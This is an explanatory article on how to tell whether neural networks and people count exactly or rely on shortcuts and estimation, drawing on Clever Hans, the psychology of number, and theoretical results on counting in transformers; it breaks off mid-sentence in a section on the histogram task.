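# Heuristic shortcuts versus true algorithms in models that appear to count

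## The problem of judging a mechanism from correct answers

To count a set is to take its items one at a time, add one to a running total for each, and report the final total. People can also find a number without counting, as when they recognise three coins at a glance or estimate the size of a crowd. Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, now give the right number on many tasks that look like counting. A network may be counting in the strict sense, estimating, or using some regularity in the test items, and correct answers alone do not establish which. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the evaluation of AI models in general as an inference, in which researchers measure performance on a task and conclude from it whether the model has some ability.

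Psychologists faced the same problem with Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who in 1904 answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Mr. von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, add, read and work out the day of the week for a date. Fraud was a poor explanation because Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks and found none.

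Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, took over the experiments that October. As a control, he included some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present did (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*). He alternated the two so that tiredness or distraction could not explain the difference in the horse's accuracy.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
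|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans also gave wrong answers, tapping 9 and later 14 for seven balls, and 12 and then 10 for six. Pfungst thought these errors were too large to be slips in counting.

With large blinders on, Hans got only two answers right in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, so the cue was visual. Pfungst eventually saw that questioners unintentionally leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right number, which stopped it. He then produced the signals on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. The first control had shown that Hans needed the questioner, and this one showed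 that he used the questioner's movements to start and stop tapping. Pfungst's finding also explained two failures that have nothing to do with arithmetic. Hans gave no correct answers to a questioner more than four and a half metres away, and he got worse towards evening.

A correct answer can come from a cue left in the test by accident, which is easy to do. In one series of tests, the horse Clever Hans got four of fourteen dates right although the questioner did not know the answers. His keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) concludes that in animal research, a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response.

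Hans took his cue from the questioner's posture, but a neural network usually finds its cue in the test items. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares Hans to an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019, which recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who retells the Hans story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, adds that a model may also answer correctly because the test question was in its training data, or because it interpolates from similar questions that were. She complains that AI researchers seldom run the control experiments that would distinguish these explanations. A habit of giving a particular answer can also look like skill. Hans tended to tap 3 under all sorts of conditions,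 so Pfungst gave little weight to a correct 3.

### Four mechanisms with the same score

In a toy task that illustrates the problem precisely, the input is a row of letters separated by single spaces, such as "a a a", and the correct output is the number of a's. A tester tries every row from one a to twenty.

A *counting procedure* starts with a total $c_0 = 0$ and goes through the row letter by letter. If letter number $t$ is an a, then $c_t = c_{t-1} + 1$; otherwise $c_t = c_{t-1}$. After the last letter, it reports the total. This is an *algorithm* in the strict sense, meaning a finite set of steps that gives the right answer for every input of the stated kind. A *lookup table* stores twenty rows with a number beside each, and has no running total or steps. A *bounded counter* is exact up to some limit and fails beyond it; suppose this one runs the same loop, but its total never goes above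 20. A *heuristic* is a rule that gives right or nearly right answers on some inputs because of a regularity that need not hold on others. Here it could be "halve the number of characters in the row, including spaces, and round up". This is also a definite procedure, but it isn't guaranteed to give the right answer for every input.

All four get every test item right. They differ on rows that the tester did not try:

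| Mechanism | 12 a's (tested) | 21 a's | 12 a's mixed with 4 b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting procedure | 12 | 21 | 12 |
| Lookup table | 12 | no entry | no entry |
| Bounded counter | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Half the length | 12 | 21 | 16 |

Testing on longer rows exposes the lookup table and the bounded counter, but the length rule would still pass at a thousand a's. Exposing it requires adding a second letter. Passing a new test rules out only the mechanisms that would have failed it, so the tester must already have some idea of what the wrong mechanism might be, as Pfungst did.

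Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein presents a general version of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. All their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", an invented function that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. For 68 + 57, an adder should answer 125 and a quadder 5, but we can't tell from the past answers which one this person is. A longer record with larger numbers could rule out this function, but it would still fit a similar one that departs from addition at a higher number.

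Favoring addition because it is the simpler hypothesis is much less justified for a trained network than for a person, for whom simplicity may be reason enough. Training rewards right answers on the training examples, and nothing guarantees that it will produce the rule a person finds most natural. In the toy task, it isn't even clear that the loop is simpler than the length rule.

### When an algorithm is true of a device

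Even if we can look inside a device, it is hard to say what "really runs the counting algorithm" means, because every real device is finite and makes mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties for the idea that a person's dispositions to answer determine which rule the person is following. The first is finitude. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so a person's dispositions fit addition and also any function that differs from it only for those numbers. The second is error. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions alone determine the rule, then 28 is correct under this person's own rule, and the person has made no mistake.

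Simon Blackburn answers the first difficulty by appealing to procedure. On his view, the answer that counts is the one the person would get by repeating the steps they are already disposed to use. Paul Boghossian objects that the very large cases would need a brain the size of the universe, and that what such a brain would do is not a fact about the person.

A more modest standard works for machines. An algorithm is true of a device, over a stated range of inputs, if the device passes through internal states that match the algorithm's steps and its answers depend on those states. A device can meet this standard and still make mistakes. If it runs the counting loop but has a 1% chance of skipping each item, it will count 20 items correctly about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$) and 100 items correctly about 37% of the time. The lookup table scores higher on every row of up to 20 items, so the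 device with the higher score is not necessarily the better candidate for a counter.

Failure from lack of memory is a separate problem. In an ordinary program, an engineer can put Blackburn's supposition into practice by giving the bounded counter a larger register and checking whether the same loop continues past 20. Extra memory doesn't help the lookup table until somebody adds more answers. Trained networks are harder to test this way because the same learned numbers determine both the rule and the memory available to run it, so it may be impossible to increase the memory without changing the rule.

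### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish competence from performance. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines *competence* as a system's underlying knowledge, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, and *performance* as the use of that knowledge under constraints such as limited memory. For example, English speakers struggle to follow a sentence with clauses nested inside clauses, although they know the grammar. Two systems can also differ in competence but perform equally well, each for different reasons.

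Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define the distinction between competence and performance without the word "knowledge", which some readers would not apply to a machine. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They object that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, doubting that successes show competence but accepting that failures show its absence. A competent model may fail because the task makes an irrelevant demand, because the model does too little computation before answering, or because a second mechanism interferes with a sound one. One of their examples involves counting. Language models did badly on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, and critics concluded that the models could not reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak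 and Lu replied that the puzzles required the solver to count letter positions, and that the models had failed at the counting.

A model may fail a counting test because of the answer format the tester requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model unable to reply in the required format can still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

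In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models of that year 480 puzzles with coloured grids and asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the grids came as text, OpenAI's o3 slightly outscored people, at about 76% against 73%. But roughly 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, against about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain, because the team could not classify about a fifth of the human rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest values and returning the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right grid. The opposite also occurred. When the same puzzles came as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% but solved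 only 29%, so it sometimes found the rule and still gave the wrong grid. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the answers fit the stated rules in over 90% of the cases the team examined.

Any failure can be excused as a "performance error", so the explanation needs to be tested. Firestone's example of the chimpanzee Nim shows how. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught Nim sign language. Nim still did not master its syntax, which strengthened the case that he lacked the competence. Researchers can likewise remove the suspected obstacle for a network and test it again. They should also make the same allowance for errors by networks and by people. Millière, in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), warns against demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while overlooking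 the slips that people make on the same task.

None of this requires a network to count the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a general method counts as competence at addition, however much it differs from the human one, but a giant table of memorised sums does not. Many mechanisms fall between these two. The bounded counter runs a real counting loop, but only over a short range. Column addition is an algorithm, yet it relies on a memorised table of single-digit sums. One network can also contain several mechanisms at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A general method had already formed in these networks while memorised answers were still causing errors on new problems. Such a network uses both an algorithm and a shortcut, and the balance between them depends on the input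 and on how far training has gone.

### Terms for neural networks

Much of the recent debate concerns language models, networks that take in text and predict what comes next. They process text as *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. A common word is often one token, so a model counting the letters in it receives a single code for the whole word, not separate letters.

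Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer recomputes every vector using its own weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The vector for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. If a model keeps a running total, the hidden states are the natural place to look for it.

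*Attention* is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the network scores the relevance of each token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of those tokens' vectors.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through the network has the same number of successive steps for five letters as for five hundred. The model gets more steps by writing out its working before it answers. This text is its *chain of thought*, and each token of it becomes input for the next pass.

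An input is *in distribution* if it resembles the examples a model was trained on, and *out of distribution* if it does not. For a network trained only on rows of one to twenty a's, a row of 21 a's is out of distribution because of its length, and a row of 12 a's and 4 b's is out of distribution because it contains b's. An experimenter who trains a small network chooses the training examples and knows exactly what they include. The training text of a commercial language model is mostly secret, so researchers often have to guess whether a given row of letters is new to the model.

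## How psychologists tell counting from estimating

People have three ways of finding the number of items in a set, which psychologists call its *numerosity*. They can *subitize* a very small set, recognising its number quickly and exactly without counting. *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* puts the limit of subitizing at three items, sometimes four. People can estimate the size of larger sets. Many psychologists attribute this ability to an *approximate number system*, which humans share with many animals and which does not need number words. People can also count with number words, which they have to learn.

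Response times help to distinguish counting from estimating in people. Beyond the subitizing range, each extra item adds roughly 250 to 350 milliseconds to the time a person needs to find the exact number, which is consistent with counting items one at a time. Response times don't help with a transformer that answers in a single pass, because its number of steps is fixed, so tests based on errors are more useful.

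People can give a fast, exact answer for some larger sets without subitizing or counting, because they know the pattern. Most people recognise the six dots on a die this way, and the process works like a lookup table.

### The counting principles and the give-N task

Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel proposed in 1978 that a correct count obeys five principles:

- *One-to-one correspondence*: every item gets exactly one tag, usually a number word.
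- *Stable order*: the tags always come in the same order.
- *Cardinality*: the last tag gives the number of items in the set.
- *Abstraction*: items of any kind can go into a count.
- *Order irrelevance*: the counter can take the items in any order.

An observer can check whether a count follows these principles by looking at any visible record of it, such as a child's pointing or the marks a language model writes before it answers.

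By the age of two or three, many children can point to each cookie on a plate while reciting number words in order, but Condry and Spelke caution that their understanding is still limited. Researchers long tested children's grasp of cardinality by asking "How many?" after a count. Children often hear this question and can learn to answer it by repeating the last word they said. This heuristic gives the right answer after every correct count, even if the child doesn't know that the word stands for the size of the set.

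In 1990 the psychologist Karen Wynn used the *give-N task*, in which the experimenter gives a child a bowl of objects and asks for a certain number of them, rather than asking how many there are. The child can't succeed by repeating a word. Le Corre, in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, describes children known as "one"-knowers, who reliably hand over one object when asked for one. When asked for a larger number, they hand over more than one object, but the amount is unrelated to the number requested.

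A child might fail this task because assembling a set is hard. Wynn's second task didn't require this. The experimenter showed the child two cards, one with N sheep and the other with N + 1, and asked the child to point to the N sheep. Both tasks showed that children learn the meaning of "one" first, then "two", then "three", so the difficulty of assembling a set can't fully explain their failures.

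Children in industrialised societies usually pass the give-N task by age four, but children of the Tsimane', an indigenous group in the Bolivian Amazon, pass it much later. In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition*, Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2022) checked whether Tsimane' children were just too shy to respond. Most were not, and Tsimane' children also learned the list of number words later than American children.

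Children can learn what counting is for without fully grasping exact number. In five studies of American three- to five-year-olds, children who understood cardinality were more likely to match one set exactly to another, but they still made mistakes. Knowing the meanings of a few number words was not enough to explain success.

### How the errors should grow

Estimating and counting predict different errors, which a tester can measure by presenting the same number many times. Suppose an estimator sees $n$ items. Its answers centre on $n$ with a standard deviation of

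$$\sigma = wn,$$

where $w$ is a constant called the *Weber fraction*. The *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore $w$ at every number. This pattern is *scalar variability*. With $w = 0.15$, the standard deviation is 1.2 at 8 items and 7.5 at 50.

The same assumption predicts how well the estimator can tell which of two sets is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the chance of choosing correctly is

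$$\Phi\left(\frac{|n_1-n_2|}{w\sqrt{n_1^2+n_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution lying below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. Multiplying both numbers by ten leaves the fraction unchanged, so only their ratio matters. This is *Weber's law* for number. With $w = 0.15$, the estimator is right about 80% of the time for 24 against 20, and equally often for 60 against 50.

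Now suppose a counter skips each item with probability $p$, independently of the others. Each item adds 1 to the total with probability $1-p$ and otherwise adds nothing, which gives it a variance of $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent items add up, so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)}.$$

If a person counting $n$ items skips each one independently with probability $p$, the mean count is $n(1-p)$ and the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{p/((1-p)n)}$, which falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a 1% skip rate, the coefficient of variation is about 3.6% at 8 items and 1.4% at 50. In *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting* (2001), Cordes, Gelman and colleagues point out that if miscounts were the only source of error, people should tell 30 from 20 more reliably than 3 from 2. Under Weber's law, the two comparisons are equally hard.

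Estimating and counting also differ in the chance of an exactly right answer. An estimate rounded to the nearest whole number is right when its error is less than a half, which happens with probability $2\Phi(0.5/(wn))-1$. The counter is right when it makes no slip, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table also includes the bounded counter with a limit of 20.

| Items | Estimator, $w = 0.15$ | Counter, 1% slips | Bounded counter, limit 20 |
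|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% | 100% |
| 8 | 32% | 92% | 100% |
| 20 | 13% | 82% | 100% |
| 21 | 13% | 81% | 0% |
| 50 | 5% | 61% | 0% |

The estimator loses most of its accuracy early, the counter declines slowly, and the bounded counter drops all at once. A real bounded counter may occasionally miscount below its limit, in which case its accuracy stays near 100% before the drop. If it keeps answering 20 beyond the limit, its answers have no spread. If it switches to estimating with $w = 0.15$, its accuracy falls from 100% at 20 items to about 13% at 21.

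A counter can also slip by counting an item twice. A skip and a double count cancel out, so a count with two slips may still give the right total. If skips and double counts are equally common and the total slip rate is 1%, the counter gets 50 items right about 64% of the time instead of 61%.

A tester cannot tell counting from estimating by the score at one number. A careless counter who skips 13% of items gets the right total for 8 items about a third of the time, about as often as the estimator does. At 50 items, the careless counter is almost never exactly right and does worse than the estimator. But the counter's answers cluster around 43 or 44, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, while the estimator's answers centre on 50 and spread three times as widely. Testers therefore need the wrong answers as well as the percentage correct, over a wide range of numbers.

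### Pressing a key without counting

Whalen, Gallistel and Gelman (1999), in *Nonverbal Counting in Humans*, looked for scalar variability in adults with a task adapted from animal research. An odd number from 7 to 25 appeared on a screen, and participants pressed a key rapidly until they felt they had reached that number. In a second task, they estimated the number of flashes in a rapid, irregularly timed sequence. In both tasks, the average answer and the spread of answers grew in proportion to the target.

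To test whether participants were judging how long they had been pressing instead of how many times, the team asked them to reproduce intervals of time. Their coefficients of variation were much higher for the intervals than for key presses, so timing alone could not account for the precision of their pressing. They were also very poor at estimating how long a given number of presses had taken.

Silent counting was harder to exclude, so Cordes and colleagues asked eight adults to say "the" aloud with every press while pressing more than five times a second. Six of the eight also counted their presses aloud in two other conditions, either with the full number words or by repeatedly counting to ten. Targets ranged from 2 to 32. Not everyone saw every target, but each person attempted each of theirs 20 times.

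The analysis plotted the logarithm of the coefficient of variation against the logarithm of the target. An estimator should give a flat line, with a slope of 0. For a counter, the coefficient is proportional to $n^{-0.5}$, so the slope should be −0.5. The average slope was −0.06 when participants said "the", −0.51 when they counted with full number words and −0.69 when they counted by tens. The slope for saying "the" was reliably different from −0.5 but not from 0. Neither counting slope was reliably different from −0.5.

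These samples are small. The team excluded one person from the full-count condition for failing to match words to presses, which left five, and the −0.51 slope was not quite significantly different from 0. Other evidence strengthens the case for two processes. Participants slowed down as they reached each new decade when saying full number words, but kept an even pace when saying "the". Two people in the "the" condition also overshot by a growing proportion as targets increased, which is hard to explain if they were silently counting to the right number.

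The coefficient varies widely between people, so a tester should pay more attention to whether it stays constant as the numbers grow. In *Estimation abilities of large numerosities in Kindergartners*, children aged five and six had average coefficients of about 0.56 and 0.58 on two estimation tasks, with individual values from 0.20 to 0.92. The coefficients mostly stayed constant, although one of the two school grades became relatively more precise at the largest numbers in one task.

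### Exceptions to scalar variability

Even among estimators, the coefficient of variation is not always constant. Testolin and McClelland (2020), in *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, reanalysed results that other researchers had treated as standard examples. They allowed the spread to follow

$$\sigma = kn^q,$$

where $q = 1$ gives scalar variability and $q = 0.5$ gives the square-root pattern of a counter. The table sets the exponents they report beside those implied by the slopes that Cordes and colleagues found.

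| Task | Exponent $q$ |
|---|---|
| Adults pressing a key while saying "the" | 0.94 |
| Adults telling apart displays of randomly placed dots | 0.85 |
| Two adults judging sets of 10 to 400 dots | 0.75 and 0.71 |
| Two rats pressing a lever | 0.55 and 0.48 |
| Adults counting presses with full number words | 0.49 |

The rat data came from an experiment that Platt and Johnson published in 1971. To earn a reward, a rat had to press one lever at least 4, 8, 16 or 24 times before pressing another. Gallistel and Gelman had presented the results as a clear example of a constant coefficient, but Testolin and McClelland found that something close to a square-root law fitted far better.

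Rats don't use number words, so a square-root law cannot prove verbal counting. One explanation comes from Meck and Church's 1983 model, in which each item adds a fixed amount to a mental accumulator and the final level represents the number. In the version that Cordes and colleagues use, memory adds noise in proportion to the level, which produces scalar variability. If the amount added for each item instead varies independently, the errors add up as they do for miscounts, and the spread grows with the square root of the number. With both sources of noise, the variance is $a^2n + w^2n^2$, where $a$ is the standard deviation of the amount added per item and $wn$ is the standard deviation of the memory noise. The second term dominates for large $n$.

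The rats' press counts still vary more than a careful counter's would. For one rat, the fitted standard deviation was about 0.66 times the square root of the number of presses. Skipping alone cannot produce a multiplier above 0.5, because the multiplier is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the chance of skipping a press, and $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25. If skips and double counts were equally common, the rat would have to miscount about 44% of its presses to produce this much spread. An accumulator that adds a variable amount for each press is a more plausible explanation.

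The accumulator adds to a total for each item in turn, which is why Gallistel and Gelman call the process "nonverbal counting", even though the total is only approximate. Scalar variability is therefore good evidence that an answer depends on a noisy quantity, but the system may still have taken the items one at a time.

### People with few number words

Researchers can test how far exact number depends on learning to count by studying adults who know few number words. Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, tested seven Pirahã, members of a small hunter-gatherer group in the Brazilian Amazon. He translated their only number words as roughly "one", "two" and "many". In most tasks, he laid out some objects and asked the participant to lay out the same number of batteries.

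Participants did fairly well with two or three objects and worse with more. In some harder versions of the tasks, accuracy fell to zero for the largest sets. But their average answers stayed close to the targets. Above three items, the coefficient of variation was constant at about 0.15, similar to that of college students who are estimating.

In one task, Gordon spaced the objects unevenly to make matching harder. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose to six but, surprisingly, was nearly perfect for seven to ten. Gordon proposed that the gaps divided the longer rows into groups of two or three, which people could match one group at a time. If he is right, they matched ten objects exactly without representing the number ten.

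Gordon took the accurate averages as a sign that participants understood the tasks, but people who thought he wanted a rough match would also have been right on average. Researchers at MIT raised this possibility in *The relationship between culture and cognition / language* and decided to work with Daniel Everett, a linguist who speaks Pirahã, to repeat the tests. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested 14 adults using spools of thread and balloons on a flat table.

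| What the participant had to match | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| A visible row, with a parallel row | 54 of 56 |
| A visible row with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| A visible row at right angles to their own | 24 of 56 |
| A row hidden after they had seen it | 24 of 56 |
| Spools dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

Frank and colleagues suspected that Gordon's batteries had rolled about on an uneven surface. Their own participants evidently understood that the match had to be exact. Success on the parallel rows required no counting, because a person can put one balloon beside each spool and stop when the spools run out. But the participants couldn't carry an exact number across time or to a different arrangement, and in the last three tasks their coefficients of variation were between 0.15 and 0.21. The team concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping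 track of exact quantities, and that people can have the idea of an exact match without them.

In a later retest, Pirahã speakers again failed to match more than three objects consistently, even with both rows in view. The evidence that they estimate in memory tasks is more consistent than the evidence about how well they can match parallel rows.

Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, worked with 55 speakers of Mundurukú, another language of the Brazilian Amazon, and ten French speakers. Mundurukú has words for one to five, but its speakers use most of them approximately. When they saw five dots, they used the word for five only 28% of the time, and they also used it for six to nine dots. They could still say which of two sets of 20 to 80 dots was larger. Their Weber fraction was 0.17, compared with 0.12 for the French speakers.

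In a further test, some dots went into a can and some came out, and participants had to work out whether none, one or two remained. Mundurukú speakers were close to perfect when fewer than four dots went in, but did much worse with larger numbers. With eight dots, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Pica and colleagues could fit the whole decline with a model that subtracts one noisy estimate from another and picks the nearest available answer, so scoring above chance on an exact task doesn't prove that someone is using exact arithmetic.

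These groups differ from French or American adults in schooling and many other ways besides language. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, therefore compared 30 Tsimane' adults with one another. Half could count only to somewhere between 6 and 20, and the other half past 40, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *Counting Ability May Emerge From the "Cognitive Technology" of Number Words*. The participants matched rows of pebbles with either a parallel row or one at right angles. The experimenters added a pebble after each correct answer and removed one after each mistake.

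With rows at right angles, the low counters began to fail between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high counters became less accurate after 28. Pitt and colleagues estimated where each person switched from exact matching to approximation, and found that this point was at or below the highest number that person could count to. This resembles a bounded counter that estimates beyond its limit. The result is stronger than a general correlation between counting and matching, because each person's count range sets an upper limit on exact matching in advance. Practice with exact quantities could still improve both skills, though.

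A short count list can support exact matching within its range. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with twenty number words. The speakers' average accuracy was about 95% or higher when they matched visible sets of 1 to 20 blocks. The researchers did not test larger sets, so we don't know whether the speakers' exact matching stops at 20.

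People who already count well can also temporarily lose access to exact number when a verbal task interferes with their use of number words, as Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) found in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*.

### Number, area and density

Some researchers doubt that the approximate number system responds to number at all. Twenty dots usually cover more area than ten and may also be more densely packed, so someone could choose the set with more dots without any sense of number. An experimenter can't remove all of these cues at once. If all the dots are the same size, the set with more dots covers more area, and making the total areas equal requires giving that set smaller dots.

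The usual remedy is to mix trials with different controls. Pica and colleagues matched some pairs on features such as dot size and others on totals such as overall brightness. Someone relying on one cue should fail when it is matched. Mundurukú speakers were right 88.3% of the time when the features were matched and 76.3% when the totals were. Both scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the difference suggests that something besides number affected their judgments. Pica and colleagues suggest that people may divide the area a set occupies by the average space around each item. This gives roughly the right number when the items are evenly spread, so someone using this heuristic could pass many tests of number.

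In 2008, Burr and Ross reported evidence that vision responds to number more directly. After people look at a large set of dots for about half a minute, a new set appears to contain fewer dots than it does. Changing the size or contrast of the dots does not remove the effect.

Anobile, Cicchini and Burr proposed that people judge number in sparse displays, where the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the number of items, and texture density in dense displays, where the spread grows as the square root of the number. Testolin and McClelland tested this idea on data from Revkin and colleagues, whose participants estimated sets of 10 to 80 dots. The coefficient of variation rose from 0.18 at 10 dots to 0.28 at 30, then fell to 0.11 at 80. Revkin and colleagues attributed the fall to the rule that no answer could exceed 80. Testolin and McClelland simulated that limit and found that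 a constant underlying coefficient still did not fit the data. Models with a switch to density fitted acceptably.

Some psychologists still doubt that there is a pure number system for sparse displays. In data on sets of 10 to 400 dots, one power law fitted the whole range, with no sign that a second was needed. Other experiments show a roughly constant coefficient from 8 to about 80 dots, so the pattern seems to depend on the task and the display.

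The area explanation does not cover sequences of flashes, which have no total area. In the key-pressing experiments, scalar variability was similar for flashes and presses. Duration is the obvious alternative cue, but evidence from timing tasks makes it an unlikely explanation. Barth argues that a truly abstract number sense would not be tied to one kind of stimulus. These results favour a sense of number that extends beyond vision, although area and density can clearly influence visual judgments.

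### Whether subitizing is a separate system

Researchers also disagree about whether subitizing is a separate process or just very precise estimation. An estimator makes few mistakes with one or two items because the spread of its estimates is small compared with the gap between neighbouring numbers. Exact answers for tiny sets therefore do not, alone, show that subitizing is a separate process.

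Gelman and Cordes favour a single nonverbal mechanism for small and large numbers. Their main evidence is the key-pressing experiment, in which the coefficient of variation showed no break between targets of 2 to 5 and larger ones. If people represented small numbers as separate, exact symbols, scalar variability should have disappeared for the small targets. Gordon objects that participants also made errors with small targets when they were counting, so the errors may have come from pressing for too long rather than from a noisy sense of number. The test for a break also used only six people, too few to exclude a modest difference.

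Cordes and colleagues acknowledge that results for small sets might differ when people see all the items at once, as they do in most subitizing experiments. Revkin and colleagues presented dots this way. In one session people named the number of dots in sets of 1 to 8, and in another they did the same for sets of 10, 20 and so on up to 80. The two series have the same ratios, so Weber's law predicts that they will be equally hard.

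Participants were fast and almost never wrong with one to four dots. With 40 dots, their coefficient of variation was 0.26. An estimator with that coefficient would get four dots right only a little over a third of the time. The participants' much higher accuracy is strong evidence that people have a more exact process for small sets they can see at once, even if they produce small numbers of key presses in the same way as large ones. Correct answers up to about four are therefore weak evidence that someone can count.

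## What theory says neural networks can count

A transformer cannot go through a long row of items one at a time in a single pass, but in theory it can still count them exactly. Theorists show this by choosing a small network's weights by hand and proving that it answers correctly. They prove limits by showing that no weights of a certain kind would work. These proofs concern what a network could compute, and training may produce something else.

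### A count stored as a share of attention

Many models put a special *start token* at the beginning of every input. Suppose $n$ identical items follow it, and the last item gives the start token and all $n$ items the same relevance score $s$. Attention turns scores into weights with the *softmax* function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the sum. The weight on the start token is then

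$$\frac{e^s}{(n+1)e^s}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the start token's vector has a 1 in some position where every item's vector has a 0, the weighted average has $1/(n+1)$ in that position, which is 0.2 for four items and 0.1 for nine. The rest of the layer is a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token's vector separately and can convert 0.2 to 4 and 0.1 to 9.

When the row also contains other symbols, the network has to give them less weight. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) construct a network in which matching tokens score 1 and other tokens score 0. If $k$ of the $L$ items match, the weight on the start token is $e/((k+1)e+(L-k))$. For a fixed $L$, this weight falls as $k$ rises, so each count still gives a different weight.

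Without a start token or any information about position, attention is well suited to finding proportions but can't recover counts. As Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, writing a sequence out twice leaves every average unchanged. The network must therefore give the same answer for "a b a" and "a b a a b a", because two thirds of the letters are a's in both. Attention needs a fixed point of reference, such as a start token, to turn a proportion into a count.

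The codes for neighbouring counts also get closer together. The relative gap between $1/(n+1)$ and $1/(n+2)$ is $1/(n+2)$, or roughly $1/n$. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Every count up to 189 has its own code in bfloat16, but 189 and 190 round to the same one. Around 500, about four neighbouring counts share each code. Low precision affects other encodings too. An ordinary running total in bfloat16 would stick at 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it back down.

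Noise in this code could make a network look like an estimator. If $x = 1/(n+1)$ has a random error proportional to its size, the count that the network decodes from it has an error proportional to $n+1$. This is almost exactly scalar variability, although the network has no accumulator. If the error in $x$ has a fixed size instead, the spread of the answers is proportional to $(n+1)^2$.

The figure of 189 is specific to this encoding, so it can't be used to predict where a real model will fail. A model could use higher precision, combine several attention heads or draw on the positions of the items. It might also fail much sooner if it gives the items unequal weights. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes a test for unequal weighting, in which a model sees one letter per turn and then chooses which of two letters occurred more often. If the model follows the counting rule, every occurrence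 affects its choice equally, regardless of its place in the sequence.

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove a broader result about precision. They compare a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If the influence of position fades with distance, the network's final vectors for the two get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, and at finite precision they eventually become identical. The team also measured the gap between the vectors in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. For rows of ones, the gap was close to the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50, while for varied digits the vectors stayed apart for longer. These measurements come from one model, but they show that repetitive rows can be a problem well before 189 items.

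### Comparing items or keeping an inventory

Behrens and colleagues study the *histogram task*, in which the network must report, for every token, how often it occurs in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. Their networks have one layer and no information about position. In the main experiments, sequences are 10 tokens long and use an alphabet of 32 symbols.

They identify two strategies. In *relation-based counting*, attention compares each token with all the others, and the number of matches changes the size of attention's output along one particular direction. The feed-forward network needs only one hidden neuron to read the count from that size. In *inventory-based counting*, attention mixes all the tokens together. The feed-forward network has a neuron for every symbol in the alphabet, and uses the one for the current token to find that symbol's share of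 the mixture.

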